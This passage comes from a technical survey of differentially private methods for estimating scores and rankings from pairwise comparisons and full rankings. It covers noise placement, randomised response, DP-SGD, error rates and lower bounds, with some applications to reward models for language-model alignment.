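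For a fixed list, the same kind of bound holds in the ℓ₁ norm. The change in the scores is M^(−1)v, where M is γI plus an average of the loss's second-derivative matrix between the two fits. Each row of the averaged matrix sums to zero and its off-diagonal entries are never positive, so M^(−1) has no negative entries and each of its columns sums to 1/γ. The absolute changes in the scores therefore sum to at most 2/γ for a flipped answer and 4/γ for a replaced comparison, however many items there are. Laplace noise of scale 2/(γε) or 4/(γε), respectively, on each score is enough.

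This noise does not shrink as the survey grows. If the 17 answers are repeated 100 times, with γ = 1, ε = 1 and only the answers private, the fitted scores are about 0.69, 0 and −0.69, and the noise on each has scale 2, which makes the ranking almost random. Noise of the same scale in the objective would typically move each score by less than 0.01 after the scores are recentred to sum to zero, because 1,700 comparisons make the objective curve sharply as the gaps between scores change. Raising γ to 100 reduces the output noise to a scale of 0.02 but also shrinks the score of A from 0.69 to 0.53.

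A strong penalty can even change the order of the items. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* explains that the penalty multiplies an item's score by roughly h_i/(h_i + γ), where h_i is the curvature from the item's own comparisons. With γ = 5, an item with a score of 1.0 and a curvature of 5 falls to about 0.5. An item with a score of 0.8 and a curvature of 50 falls only to about 0.73, so it now ranks above the first.

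### Why sparse comparisons make it worse

Some datasets nearly reach the bound ‖v‖/γ. Suppose there are two groups of ten items, with many comparisons inside each group and only one between them. The relative level of the groups then depends on the answer to that one comparison. With γ = 1, flipping that answer moves each of the 20 scores by about 0.095, for a total change of about 1.9, just under the limit of 2.

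If the office may treat the pairs as public, it can use the fact that a well-connected survey is more stable. Suppose it forbids score gaps above 2. Each comparison then contributes curvature of at least σ′(2) ≈ 0.105, and one flipped answer moves the scores by at most

√2/(0.105λ + γ),

where λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of connectivity. If people compare every pair of 300 items once, λ = 300 and the scores move by at most 0.045, even with no penalty. If they compare only neighbouring items in a chain, λ is about 0.0001. The formula then gives a limit above 100,000, so only the penalty or the cap on the gaps offers any protection. And if the pairs are private, the office can't set the noise from the connectivity it happens to observe, because that would reveal something about them.

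Qiao and colleagues run into the same problem with a different way of estimating the scores. They imagine a walker who moves between items, going from i to j more often the more often j beat i. With enough data, the share of time that the walker spends at each item is proportional to its strength, e^(θ_i). Qiao and colleagues apply one-shot selection to these shares, with a sensitivity of

s = 2/(cd(1 − ρ)),

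where c is the number of comparisons per pair and d is roughly the largest number of opponents any item has. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when the walker takes a long time to get from one part of the graph to another. The privacy guarantee assumes a known limit on ρ.

Even in a dense graph, this bound is too loose for small surveys. With 300 items and one comparison for every pair, s is at least 0.0067, twice the average share of 0.0033. The formula 2ts/ε then gives a noise scale of at least 5 for selecting the top 75 items at ε = 0.2. Reducing the noise scale to the size of an average share would take about 1,500 comparisons per pair. This is probably a large part of why noisy win counts easily beat the one-shot method in Cai and colleagues' simulations.

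### Noisy gradients

A developer can instead add noise throughout the fit. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD:

1. Draw a random batch of comparisons.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each one separately.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a chosen limit C to length C. This is clipping.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
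5. Move θ a small step against the result, and bring it back into the allowed set if it has left.

Adding or removing a record changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C. The noise protects the whole record, including the prompt and the responses, because the record affects θ only through its gradient. To protect a person's records together, the developer can average that person's gradients and clip the average.

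The Bradley-Terry loss with a linear reward suits this method well. One comparison has the gradient (σ(x·θ) − y)x. The factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and x has length at most 2G, so

‖(σ(x·θ) − y)x‖ ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ 2G.

With C = 2G, clipping never changes a gradient. Cho and Sun give this as one reason to add the noise while fitting the reward model. Developers can enforce the limit G by normalising the features that a frozen language model produces. Gradients in policy training have no such limit.

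A smaller clipping threshold C means less noise but can bias the fit. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, and x = 1. Without clipping, the gradients cancel at a fitted probability of 80%, where each win for A has a gradient of magnitude 0.2 and each loss has one of magnitude 0.8. With C = 0.5, the magnitude for each loss is capped at 0.5, and the gradients cancel at 87.5%, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2 × 0.5. The fitted score gap rises from 1.39 to 1.95, and more data won't correct this bias.

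Every step uses the private data again, so the privacy losses accumulate. For Gaussian noise, T releases with standard deviation ς reveal no more than one release with standard deviation ς/√T. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 steps, using all the data each time, with a total budget of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. A single release would need noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7 times the sensitivity, so each of the 1,000 steps needs 3.7 × √1,000, or about 118 times the sensitivity. Dividing ε and δ by 1,000 would instead require about 3,600 times the sensitivity at every step, because that method ignores the fact that the losses are random and rarely all reach their worst case together.

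This also makes using many steps less wasteful than it sounds. The average of 1,000 independent noise terms, each with a standard deviation of 118, has a standard deviation of 3.7, the same as for a single release. Early gradients, taken when θ is far from the answer, still use some of the privacy budget. Random batches reduce the privacy loss further, since an observer doesn't know which steps used a particular record. Cho and Sun leave these calculations to Opacus, a software library that calculates how much noise to add from the privacy target and the training settings.

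Cai and colleagues prefer to add noise once, to the objective, because this avoids adding it at every gradient step and makes the error in each score easier to analyse. However, Cai, Wang and Zhang (2023) prove in *Score Attack* that noisy gradient descent reaches the optimal error rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a family of models that includes logistic regression.

The privacy proof for noisy gradients doesn't require the loss to be convex or training to converge, so developers can use the method to train whole neural networks. However, every trainable weight gets its own noise. With a million weights, the noise vector is about 1,000 times as long as the noise on a single weight, while clipping still limits each record's gradient to length C. The gradients of a deep network also have no natural limit like 2G, so clipping shortens more of them.

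### The methods side by side

The middle columns concern the privacy guarantee. A method may still need a convex loss to find accurate scores.

| Where the noise goes | Needs a convex loss? | Needs an exact solution? | Works for whole neural networks? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | No | No | Yes, but protects only the answers | Scores |
| Objective | Yes* | Yes, or extra noise* | No | Scores |
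| Win counts | No | No fit needed | No | An order, or scores after a further fit |
| Counts, one-shot selection | No | No fit needed | No | The set of top items |
| Final scores | Yes | No, if the noise also covers the solver's error | No | Scores |
| Gradients | No | No | Yes | Scores |

*Not if only the answers are private, the reward is linear, and the solver sees the answers only through the noisy sum.

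## Top choices and full rankings under Plackett-Luce

The student survey on immigration could collect more than pairwise comparisons. Each student could see all four statements and either pick the one they agree with most or rank all four. The Plackett-Luce model covers both kinds of data, but a full ranking reveals far more about a person. A top choice among K options has K possible values, which is 4 here, while a full ranking has K!, or 24. The full ranking reveals the top choice and the order of all six pairs.

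Reward models can also learn from full rankings. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model ranks three to five images of a task by how much progress they show, and these rankings train a Plackett-Luce reward model. Privacy becomes a concern when people do the ranking. We assume for now that the options are public and only the person's choice or ranking is private.

### Randomising a top choice

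Chowdhury and colleagues extend their method from pairs to top choices among K options. The phone sends the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and each of the other options with probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). This K-way randomised response is ε-private because the two probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε, and it reduces to the rule for pairs when K = 2.

As with pairs, this amounts to replacing some answers with a random pick from the options. The share that escapes replacement is

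r_K = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + K − 1).

The privacy cost depends on 1/r_K. These are the values at ε = 1:

| Options | Phone sends the truth | 1/r_K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 2.16 |
| 4 | 48% | 3.33 |
| 8 | 28% | 5.66 |

Suppose the four statements have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of students pick them. At ε = 1, the reported shares are 29.5%, 26.5%, 23.5% and 20.5%. A naive fit to these shares gives a log-strength gap of 0.36 between the top and bottom statements, when the true gap is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

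The correction works as it does for pairs. Let p_y be the model's probability that option y is the top choice, and let ỹ be the reported choice. Chowdhury and colleagues use the gradient

ĝ = (1/(e^ε + K − 1)) Σ_y ∇log p_y − ∇log p_ỹ.

Averaged over the phone's randomness, ∇log p_ỹ equals r_K times its value for the true choice, plus a sum that the first term cancels. This leaves r_K times the ordinary gradient, as with pairs.

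The same correction can be written as a loss. The reported option gets the value z = (e^ε + K − 2)/(e^ε − 1), and every other option gets z = −1/(e^ε − 1). With four options at ε = 1, these values are 2.75 and −0.58. On average, z is 1 for the true choice and 0 for the rest. If u_j is the reward of option j, the corrected loss is log Σ e^(u_j) − Σ z_j u_j. The z values appear only in a term that is linear in the rewards, so the loss is convex in the rewards at every ε.

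With 1,000 students, the corrected share of the least popular statement has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 without privacy.

For one pass through N answers, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of θ is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(G/(γκ)) · (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √(log log N / N),

where κ measures how well the feature differences cover every direction, and γ = e^(−4GB)/2. The constants are loose. With GB = 1 and K = 2, this γ is about 11 times smaller than the one in their theorem for pairs, so the bound is about 11 times larger for the same data. The dependence on ε and K is more informative. Going from two options to four raises the privacy factor from 2.16 to 3.33, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.4 times as many answers.

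A top choice among four also contains more information than a choice between two, so this doesn't settle which question to ask. When the four scores are nearly equal, a true top choice contains as much information about them as 1.5 true answers about randomly chosen pairs. Information here means Fisher information, which determines the standard error in large samples. Randomisation multiplies this information by r_K². At ε = 1, a randomised top choice contains 0.63 times as much information as a randomised answer about a pair. The two questions are equally informative at ε ≈ 2.1, so a survey that needs stronger privacy than that should show each student two of the four statements.

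The same switch removes K from the error bound. If respondents compare only two of the K options, chosen at random, the theorem for pairs applies, with a factor of 2.16 at ε = 1 for any K. The growth with K therefore comes from K-way randomised response, and may not be unavoidable when learning the scores. Chowdhury and colleagues prove lower bounds only for pairs, so the factor (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1) has no matching lower bound for K above 2.

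### Sending a full ranking from the phone

Now suppose each student ranks all four statements, and the privacy guarantee of ε = 1 covers the whole ranking. Any two rankings then count as neighbours, even a ranking and its reverse.

The simplest method applies randomised response to the 24 orders, treating each as a separate option. It reports the true order with probability e/(e + 23) ≈ 11%, and 1/r is 15. It also ignores the structure of a ranking, because it is as likely to reverse the whole order as to swap the last two statements.

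Another method follows the stages of the model. The loss for a ranking i_1, i_2, …, i_K is a sum over its K − 1 choices:

Σ_{j=1}^{K−1} [ log(e^(θ_{i_j}) + … + e^(θ_{i_K})) − θ_{i_j} ].

The phone can randomise one stage at a time with a budget of ε/(K − 1) each:

1. Report the student's favourite of the four statements through 4-way randomised response.
2. Remove the reported statement from the list, whether or not it was the true favourite.
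3. Report the student's favourite of the remaining three through 3-way randomised response, remove the reported statement, and do the same for the last two.

Composition gives a total privacy loss of ε. Under Plackett-Luce, a false report at the first stage doesn't spoil the later ones, so the analyst can correct each stage separately. In the model's Gumbel form, a person ranks options by their score plus a random error, and the largest sum in any group is independent of which option has it. The earlier reports depend only on how the removed options compare with the largest sum among those left. They are therefore independent of which remaining option has that sum, and each stage follows the usual formula for randomised top choices.

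The phone could also break the ranking into its six pairs and randomise each at ε/6. Each pair in a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores, so the corrections for pairs still give the right answer in large samples.

The pairs from a ranking are not independent, however. If four statements have equal scores, six independent answers form a consistent order only 24 times in 64, while the six pairs from a ranking always do. Xu and colleagues assume that one person's pairwise answers are independent, so their error bounds don't cover pairs from a ranking. Ignoring the dependence doesn't bias the scores, but it makes them look too precise. With 1,000 true rankings of nearly equal statements, the standard error of each score is about 0.035, but a formula for independent pairs gives 0.027. At ε/6 per pair, the privacy noise is so large that the dependence hardly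 matters.

In the best of these methods, the survey picks one of the six pairs at random, without looking at the ranking, and the phone sends only the order of that pair, randomised with the full ε. This protects the whole ranking, because nothing else about it leaves the phone.

The table compares the methods at ε = 1 for four statements with nearly equal scores. Rows marked "direct derivation" are calculated from randomised response, composition and the Plackett-Luce formula. The other rows rely on a published error bound.

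| What the phone sends | People needed for the same accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One random pair, at ε | 1 | Theorem for pairs, Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Top choice, at ε | 1.6 | Theorem for top choices, Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Three stages, at ε/3 each | 3.7 | Direct derivation |
| All six pairs, at ε/6 each | 5.2 | Direct derivation |
| The whole order, at ε | 12.5 | Direct derivation |

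Without privacy, a full ranking is the most informative option, worth 3.8 random pairs. Randomisation changes this because information is proportional to r², and r is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small. Splitting the budget over six answers therefore cuts the information in each by a factor of about 36, so the six together carry about a sixth of the information that one answer would carry with the whole budget.

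The probability of reporting the true order is also a poor guide to accuracy. The three-stage method reports the entire order correctly 7.6% of the time, compared with 11% for 24-way randomised response, yet it needs less than a third as many people for the same accuracy. A report that is wrong at one stage still contains useful information at the others.

### Rankings held by a trusted office

A central office can instead add noise to the objective for top choices, much as it does for pairs. The Plackett-Luce loss depends on the answers only through the number of times each option came first. Changing one answer changes only two of these counts, so the Laplace noise of scale 2/ε used for pairs is enough for any K. With features, the curvature again doesn't depend on which option won, so the Gaussian proof that Chowdhury and colleagues state only for pairs carries over. Spreading false reports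 over K options therefore reduces accuracy only under local privacy.

A full ranking can move the gradient further. At each stage, the gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the chosen option's entry. The absolute values of its entries add up to less than 2, so the K − 1 stages together contribute less than 2(K − 1).

The limit stays at 2(K − 1), rather than doubling, when one order of the same options replaces another. We can show this by adding a final stage in which only one option is left. This stage contributes nothing, and with it each option is chosen exactly once in both orders, so the actual choices cancel. The first-stage predictions also cancel, because both orders start from the same list. This leaves K − 1 sets of predicted probabilities for each order, and each set sums to 1. With features of length up to G, the same argument limits the change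 in the gradient to 2G(K − 1).

For four options, one ranking can therefore move the gradient by up to 6, compared with 2 for a top choice. A ranking comes close to this limit when one option has a far higher estimated strength than the others but is ranked last.

The curvature now depends on the private data too. If A comes first, the second stage compares B, C and D; if B comes first, it compares A, C and D. The determinants in the privacy proof no longer cancel, so the penalty γ must control them. A stage with n options adds a matrix whose diagonal sums to at most 1 − 1/n. The first stage is common to both orders, and for K = 4 the later ones add at most 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. The noise scale b and the penalty are large enough if

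6/b + 7/(6γ) ≤ ε.

At ε = 1, a penalty of 10 allows Laplace noise of scale 6.8. This condition is derived directly for a fixed list of items, using the same proof as for private pairs.

Breaking the rankings into pairs is simpler for the office as well. It can count how often each statement beats another within the rankings, add noise to the win totals and fit the Bradley-Terry model. As in the earlier example with the same four statements, one student can change these totals by at most 8, so the noise has scale 8/ε. Everyone ranks the same list, so the pairs are public. This means there is no condition on the penalty and the solver can stop early.

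Although 8 is more than 6.8, the loss for six pairs curves more sharply than the Plackett-Luce loss, so the same noise moves the scores less. With 1,000 rankings of nearly equal statements at ε = 1, the privacy noise has a standard deviation of about 0.010 per score with win totals and 0.013 with the full likelihood. The sampling error is about 0.035 with either method. If each student's phone instead sends one randomised pair, the standard error is about 0.145.

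Zhang and colleagues give a published guarantee for full rankings with noisy gradients. It protects all the rankings from one person, with public prompts and responses. For U people who each rank k lists, the expected error is at most, up to logarithms,

K² · (G/(κγ)) · [1/√(kU) + √d/(√k · U · ε)].

The method averages each person's gradients, checks that most people's averages lie close together, and drops outliers. When each person contributes k rankings, the averages vary less from person to person as k grows, so the privacy noise can shrink roughly as 1/√k for a given number of people.

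The factor K² is probably an artefact of the proof. It multiplies both terms, including the one unrelated to privacy, so the bound becomes four times larger when K rises from 2 to 4, even though a ranking of four nearly equal items contains 3.8 times as much information as one random pair. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound only for pairs, which leaves open how the best achievable error depends on K.

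### Protecting the place of one item

Some methods reduce the noise by protecting less than the whole ranking. In *Ranking Differential Privacy*, Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023) call two rankings neighbours if they agree on the order of all items except one. Moving a single film from the top of a list to the bottom gives a neighbour, but reversing the list doesn't.

One method draws a synthetic ranking for each person from the Mallows model, a 1957 model in which each pair reversed from the person's true ranking multiplies the probability by e^(−λ). Moving one of K items changes the order of at most K − 1 pairs, and the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 is the same for every true ranking. Setting λ = ε/(K − 1) therefore gives ε-privacy for the place of any one item. To sample a ranking, the algorithm takes the items in their true order and inserts them one by one into a new list, favoring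 positions closer to the true one.

With four items and ε = 1, the method returns the true order 10% of the time, each order with two neighbours swapped 7% of the time, and the reverse order 1.4% of the time. Unlike 24-way randomised response, it makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

The same ε gives less protection here than in the methods above. Moving one item changes the order of at most K − 1 pairs, while reversing the whole ranking changes all K(K − 1)/2. An ε of 1 for one item's place therefore corresponds to an ε of K/2 for the whole ranking, which is 5 for a list of ten.

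The output is a ranking for each person, without scores. These synthetic rankings no longer follow the Plackett-Luce model, and fitting the model to them directly would shrink the gaps between scores. An exact correction would have to add up the probabilities of all the true rankings that could have produced each synthetic one, which is 24 rankings for four items and about 3.6 million for ten. Xu and colleagues instead use the synthetic rankings to learn personalised rankings. They prove that this still works as the number of users grows, if ε falls slightly more slowly than one over the square root of that number.

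Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment*, use the same kind of neighbour and release even less. A person ranks eight responses, and the phone reports only a noisy split of them into four good and four bad. Chen, Yu and colleagues describe listwise alignment under local privacy as unexplored before their work. This claim covers only whole lists in language-model training, since Chowdhury and colleagues had already studied top choices and Xu and colleagues had studied rankings in general.

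The phone weights the responses from 3.5 for the best down to −3.5 for the worst, in steps of 1. It picks a set of four with probability proportional to e^(ηS), where S is the sum of their weights. Moving one response in the ranking changes S by at most 4, so η = ε/4 gives ε-privacy for that response's place.

This method puts most of the errors near the middle of the ranking, where a wrong label does less harm because the responses are only just good or bad. At ε = 1, it labels the best response as bad 27% of the time and the fourth-best 46% of the time. Ordinary randomised response, applied to each of the eight labels, mislabels each response 38% of the time.

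Chen and colleagues train language models on the labels with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each response. They measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before preference training, and average the results over four tests.

| | No noise | Their method, ε = 1 | Randomised response, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.8% | 52.9% | 51.1% |
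| Mistral-7B | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.7% |

The advantage over randomised response is small but appears at all three privacy levels tested. The method also outperformed randomised response with two further training seeds for Mistral-7B at ε = 1. However, the rankings came from a reward model's scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people disagree with each other.

Chen and colleagues note that protecting a whole ranking of K responses could require a privacy budget of up to (K − 1)ε, or 7ε for eight responses. For this mechanism it is exactly 4ε, because replacing the best four with the worst four changes S by 16. Randomised response on the eight labels also gives 4ε, so the comparison remains fair. But a phone with a whole-ranking budget of 4 could instead report the order of one random pair, and the report would be correct 98% of the time. This option would produce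 data that fit the Bradley-Terry model, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

### One ranking for the whole group

Kemeny aggregation combines many people's rankings into one without assuming a model of choice. It selects the ranking that disagrees with people's rankings on the fewest pairs, on average. Finding this ranking exactly is NP-hard even for four input rankings, so practical algorithms approximate it.

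Alabi, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) gave private algorithms whose average disagreement is at most a multiple of the best possible, plus an error caused by the noise. Hillebrand and Manurangsi improve on these. One of their algorithms estimates how far people placed each item from each position, then assigns items to positions to minimize the total distance. Between two rankings, the total distance that items move is between one and two times the number of reversed pairs. The result therefore has at most twice the best possible number of disagreements, plus the error from the noise. The earlier algorithms with the same noise error guaranteed about five times the best possible number.

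The table gives the additive error for m items and U people, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Privacy | Error with at most twice the best disagreement | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Central, δ = 0 | m³/(εU) | m³/(εU) |
| Central, δ > 0 | m^2.5/(εU) | m^2.5/(εU) |
| Local | m^2.5/(ε√U) | None known |

The privacy guarantee covers each person's whole ranking. The error bound is not very informative for small surveys, because a ranking of m items has only about m²/2 pairs to get wrong. With δ = 0, the error term falls below m²/2 only when U exceeds roughly 2m/ε.

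In the central setting, the 2-approximation algorithm is nearly optimal, but a gap remains between the upper and lower error bounds for algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the best ranking in reasonable time. Hillebrand and Manurangsi reduce the additive error of these algorithms to about m^3.86/(εU) with δ = 0 and m^2.95/(εU) with δ > 0. The lower bounds are in the table.

Kemeny aggregation produces only a ranking, so it can't supply the scores a reward model needs. If A ranks above B, A may have won 51% of their comparisons or 99%. A ranking may be enough for an organisation that only needs to publish an order, and the method still makes sense when people's choices don't follow Plackett-Luce.

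## How much accuracy privacy must cost: error rates and lower bounds

Better analysis can show that a private method needs less noise. In objective perturbation, a tighter proof cut the noise by more than half. But every method with a given privacy guarantee must lose some accuracy, and a lower bound shows how much of that loss is unavoidable.

The usual measure is minimax error. A method's average error depends on the true scores, and its worst-case error is its largest average error over all possible sets of scores. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method with the required privacy can achieve. The worst case matters because a method that ignores the data and always publishes zeros is perfectly private, and it is exactly right if all the items are equal.

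Analysing one method gives an upper bound on minimax error, while a lower bound must be proved for every possible method. If the two bounds match up to a constant factor, they give the rate, which is how the error changes when a survey doubles in size or ε halves. The rate leaves out constants, so it doesn't give the size of the error.

### The rates in one notation

Chowdhury and colleagues prove bounds for label privacy when items have features, using randomised answers in the local setting and a noisy objective in the central one. Cai and colleagues do the same for a fixed list of items when a trusted curator holds the data. Xu and colleagues cover the case where people choose their own privacy levels.

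| Protected unit | What the error measures | Error without privacy | Effect of privacy | Do the bounds match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, local | Predicted score gaps | √(d/N) | Adds (1/(e^ε − 1))√(d/N) | Up to a factor exponential in GB |
| Answer, central | Length of the error in θ | d/(G√N) | Adds between √d/(εN) and d^1.5/(GεN) | No, they differ by a factor of order d |
| Comparison, central | Score of the worst item | √(log m/(mq)) | Adds log m/(mqε) | Yes, if δ is extremely small |
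| Person, central | Score of the worst item | √(m log m/U) | Adds m log m/(Uε) | Yes, if k is fixed and δ is extremely small |
| Answer, local, personal levels | Score of the worst item | √(1/(mUq)) | Divides the data by 1/R | Up to a logarithm |

The error in predicted gaps is the root-mean-square error of x·θ over the comparisons in the data. The central row for answers applies when the features spread evenly over all d directions, and it omits a factor of √log(1/δ). In the last row, q is the share of pairs that each person compares, and R is the average of ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² over people. The effective amount of data is therefore R times the real amount.

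### Local privacy multiplies the data

The upper bound for local label privacy is proportional to

(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/N).

The first factor equals 1 + 2/(e^ε − 1), so the table can show the error added by privacy as a separate term of the same form as the lower bound. Since the error shrinks as 1/√N, offsetting this factor takes ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))² times as many answers. This multiplier equals 1/r², where r is the share of answers that are not replaced by a coin toss.

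This multiplier is exact for evenly matched items. For other pairs, the large-sample variance of the fitted gap gives

Q(1 − Q)/(r²P(1 − P)),

where P is the true win rate and Q is the win rate after randomisation.

| ε | Data needed, evenly matched pair | Data needed, favourite wins 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 times | 5,700 times |
| 0.5 | 17 times | 220 times |
| 1 | 4.7 times | 53 times |
| 2.5 | 1.4 times | 6.5 times |

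A survey designer who wants exact scores under local privacy should therefore avoid asking about pairs with an obvious winner.

### Central privacy adds a cost that fades

In the central setting, the error from privacy noise shrinks as 1/N, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√N. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the noise being added only once. Under local privacy, each of N phones adds its own independent noise, and the total grows as √N. Dividing by N leaves an error of order 1/√N, so the error from privacy noise never becomes small relative to the sampling error.

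Suppose N people compare two evenly matched items at ε = 0.1. A trusted office can protect each answer by adding Laplace noise of scale 10 to the number of wins for A. These are the standard errors of the estimated win rate:

| N | No privacy | Central | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0052 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 | 0.010 |

Neither private estimate is much use with 100 answers. With 10,000, the central estimate is almost as accurate as the ordinary one and more accurate than a local estimate from a million answers. The two sources of error in the central estimate are equal at N = 8/ε², which is 800 answers here.

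### When privacy noise overtakes sampling error

Under comparison-level privacy, the two terms in the table are equal when

ε = √(log m/(mq)).

For 300 items with every pair compared (m = 300 and q = 1), this gives ε = 0.14. If people compare only a quarter of the pairs, it gives ε = 0.28. Taken at face value, these values imply that privacy noise would be the smaller problem at any ε commonly used in practice.

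However, this calculation sets both hidden constants to 1. If the privacy term's constant is five times the other, the crossing point moves from 0.14 to 0.7.

For nearly equal items, the constants can be calculated from the noise. Each item has about 300 comparisons, and each comparison adds ¼ to the curvature, so a noise term w_i moves that item's score by about w_i/75. Each score's sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.115, and the largest of the 300 sampling errors in a typical survey is about 0.35. The largest of 300 Laplace noise terms is typically about six times the noise scale.

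| Calculation | ε at which the two errors are equal |
|---|---|
| Rates with both constants set to 1 | 0.14 |
| Worst item, noise scale 2/ε | 0.46 |
| Worst item, noise scale 8/ε | 1.8 |

Cai and colleagues use the scale 8/ε, but 2/ε is enough when it is public knowledge that each pair was compared exactly once. The quadratic penalty hardly affects these figures because it shrinks both kinds of error by about the same factor.

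The realistic crossing point, where privacy and sampling cause equal error, is therefore three to thirteen times the one implied by the rates. At ε = 1, which of the two causes the larger error depends only on the choice of noise scale.

### Why more items can help or hurt

In the table, the comparison-level error falls as m grows, while the person-level error rises. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental difference in how much the two kinds of privacy reduce accuracy, but much of the difference comes from how they assume the data grow.

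In the comparison-level model, every pair of items is compared with the same probability q. At q = 1, going from 100 items to 200 raises the total number of comparisons from 4,950 to 19,900 and the number per item from 99 to 199, so each item's estimated score becomes more accurate.

In their person-level model, U people give k answers each, however long the list is. If 1,000 people give five answers each, each item gets about 100 comparisons in a list of 100 items, but about 50 in a list of 200.

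Both rates come from one formula. If each item has about c comparisons and the noise has scale b, the error is of order

√(log m/c) + b log m/c.

For comparison-level privacy, c is about mq and b is proportional to 1/ε. For person-level privacy, c is 2Uk/m and b is proportional to k/ε, so k cancels in the second term, leaving m log m/(Uε). If an office using comparison-level privacy could collect only a fixed number N of comparisons, c would be 2N/m, and adding items would increase the error there too.

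### People who choose different levels

When privacy budgets differ from person to person, Xu and colleagues' upper bound on the error is √(log(mU)/(mUqR)), and their lower bound is the same without the logarithmic factor. The factor R therefore reduces the effective amount of data.

In the earlier example, 500 people chose ε = 0.2 and 500 chose ε = 3. The squared factors are about 0.01 and 0.82, so R is 0.41 and the 1,000 people count as 415. If all 1,000 had chosen ε = 0.2, they would count as 10.

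More items also reduce the error in this formula, because each person compares a share q of all the pairs. But the number of answers each person gives then grows roughly as m², and the total privacy loss grows with it. If people instead split a fixed total ε over their answers, every extra question makes the estimate worse, as happened when phones split the budget over the six pairs in a ranking.

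### From score errors to the top items

A bound on the worst item's error leads directly to a guarantee about the ranking. If no score is off by more than e, two items whose true scores differ by more than 2e can't swap places. To find the top t items, it is enough that the scores of items t and t + 1 differ by more than that. Under comparison-level privacy, the required gap is of order

√(log m/(mq)) + log m/(mqε),

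and Cai and colleagues prove that the chance of a mistake is then at most of order 1/m⁵.

They also show that noisy win counts recover the top items at the same threshold. Here the gap is between items' average win probabilities, so the result doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Two items whose average win rates differ by g have expected win totals that differ by mqg. This difference must exceed both the largest random deviations in the totals, of order √(mq log m), and the largest noise added for privacy, of order log m/ε. Dividing by mq gives the threshold.

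For 300 items at q = 1 and ε = 1, the threshold with both constants set to 1 is a difference of 0.157 in win rate, or 47 wins. The standard deviation of the lead is about 13 wins, including the noise. The threshold is well over three standard deviations because selecting the top 75 requires the right order for all 16,875 pairs of one top item and one item outside the top 75.

An office that can tolerate u wrong items in the top set needs a gap only between the items ranked t − u and t + u + 1, so items near the boundary can be almost tied.

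Recovering the full ranking is much harder. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so with 300 items the average gap between neighbours is at most about 0.0033, or one win in 300 comparisons. Even without privacy, the difference between two items' win totals has a standard deviation of about 12 wins. With m items, the error in each score is of order 1/√m, but the gaps between neighbours are of order 1/m. Adding items therefore shrinks the gaps faster than the errors, and doesn't make the full order easier to recover, even under comparison-level privacy.

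Xu and colleagues point out that a method can rank items correctly without estimating their scores accurately. Suppose three items have true scores of 2, 0 and −2, and a method publishes 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The order is right, but the published scores predict that the first item beats the second 55% of the time, instead of the true 88%. If the method always shrinks scores tenfold, more data won't correct them, even though the order stays right.

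When items are far apart, noise also affects their order less than their scores. At ε = 1, noise of scale 2 has about a one-in-a-million chance of reversing a lead of 30 wins. Noise affects the order of close items more than their scores, since tiny score errors can reverse them.

### Why no method can avoid the central cost

Lower-bound proofs reduce estimation to identifying which of several possible sets of true scores produced the data. They show that a private output can't reliably identify the correct set, so any private method must make a large error for at least one of them.

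In the simplest setting, A and B are compared N times, and A's expected share of wins is either ½ or ½ + Δ. Turning data from the first case into data from the second requires changing about NΔ of B's wins into wins for A, on average.

Under ε-differential privacy, changing D answers can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^(εD). Shifting A's win rate by Δ changes about NΔ of the N answers. If NΔ = 1/ε, the factor is about e, so no test on the private output can distinguish the two win rates with high confidence. The unavoidable error in the win rate is therefore of order 1/(εN). For example, with 10,000 answers and ε = 0.1, shifting A's win rate by 0.001 changes about ten answers, which is too few for a private output to reveal reliably.

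Sampling error gives a separate limit. A's number of wins varies by about √N by chance, so the worlds are hard to tell apart when NΔ is below √N. Adding the two limits gives the form of the central rates.

The **private Fano** argument explains the factor log m in the ranking bounds, which the two-world game does not. In this argument, one unknown item among m/2 candidates is strong. It beats every other item with probability ½ + Δ, and all other pairs are evenly matched.

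Suppose a private method names the strong item correctly with probability at least ½ in every world. Moving from the world where item a is strong to the one where item b is strong takes about D = 2mqΔ changes, half of them to a's results and half to b's. In a's world, the method must therefore name b with probability at least ½e^(−εD). The same is true for each of the m/2 − 1 wrong candidates, and together their probabilities can't exceed ½. So

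(m/2 − 1) e^(−εD) ≤ 1, which means εD ≥ log(m/2 − 1).

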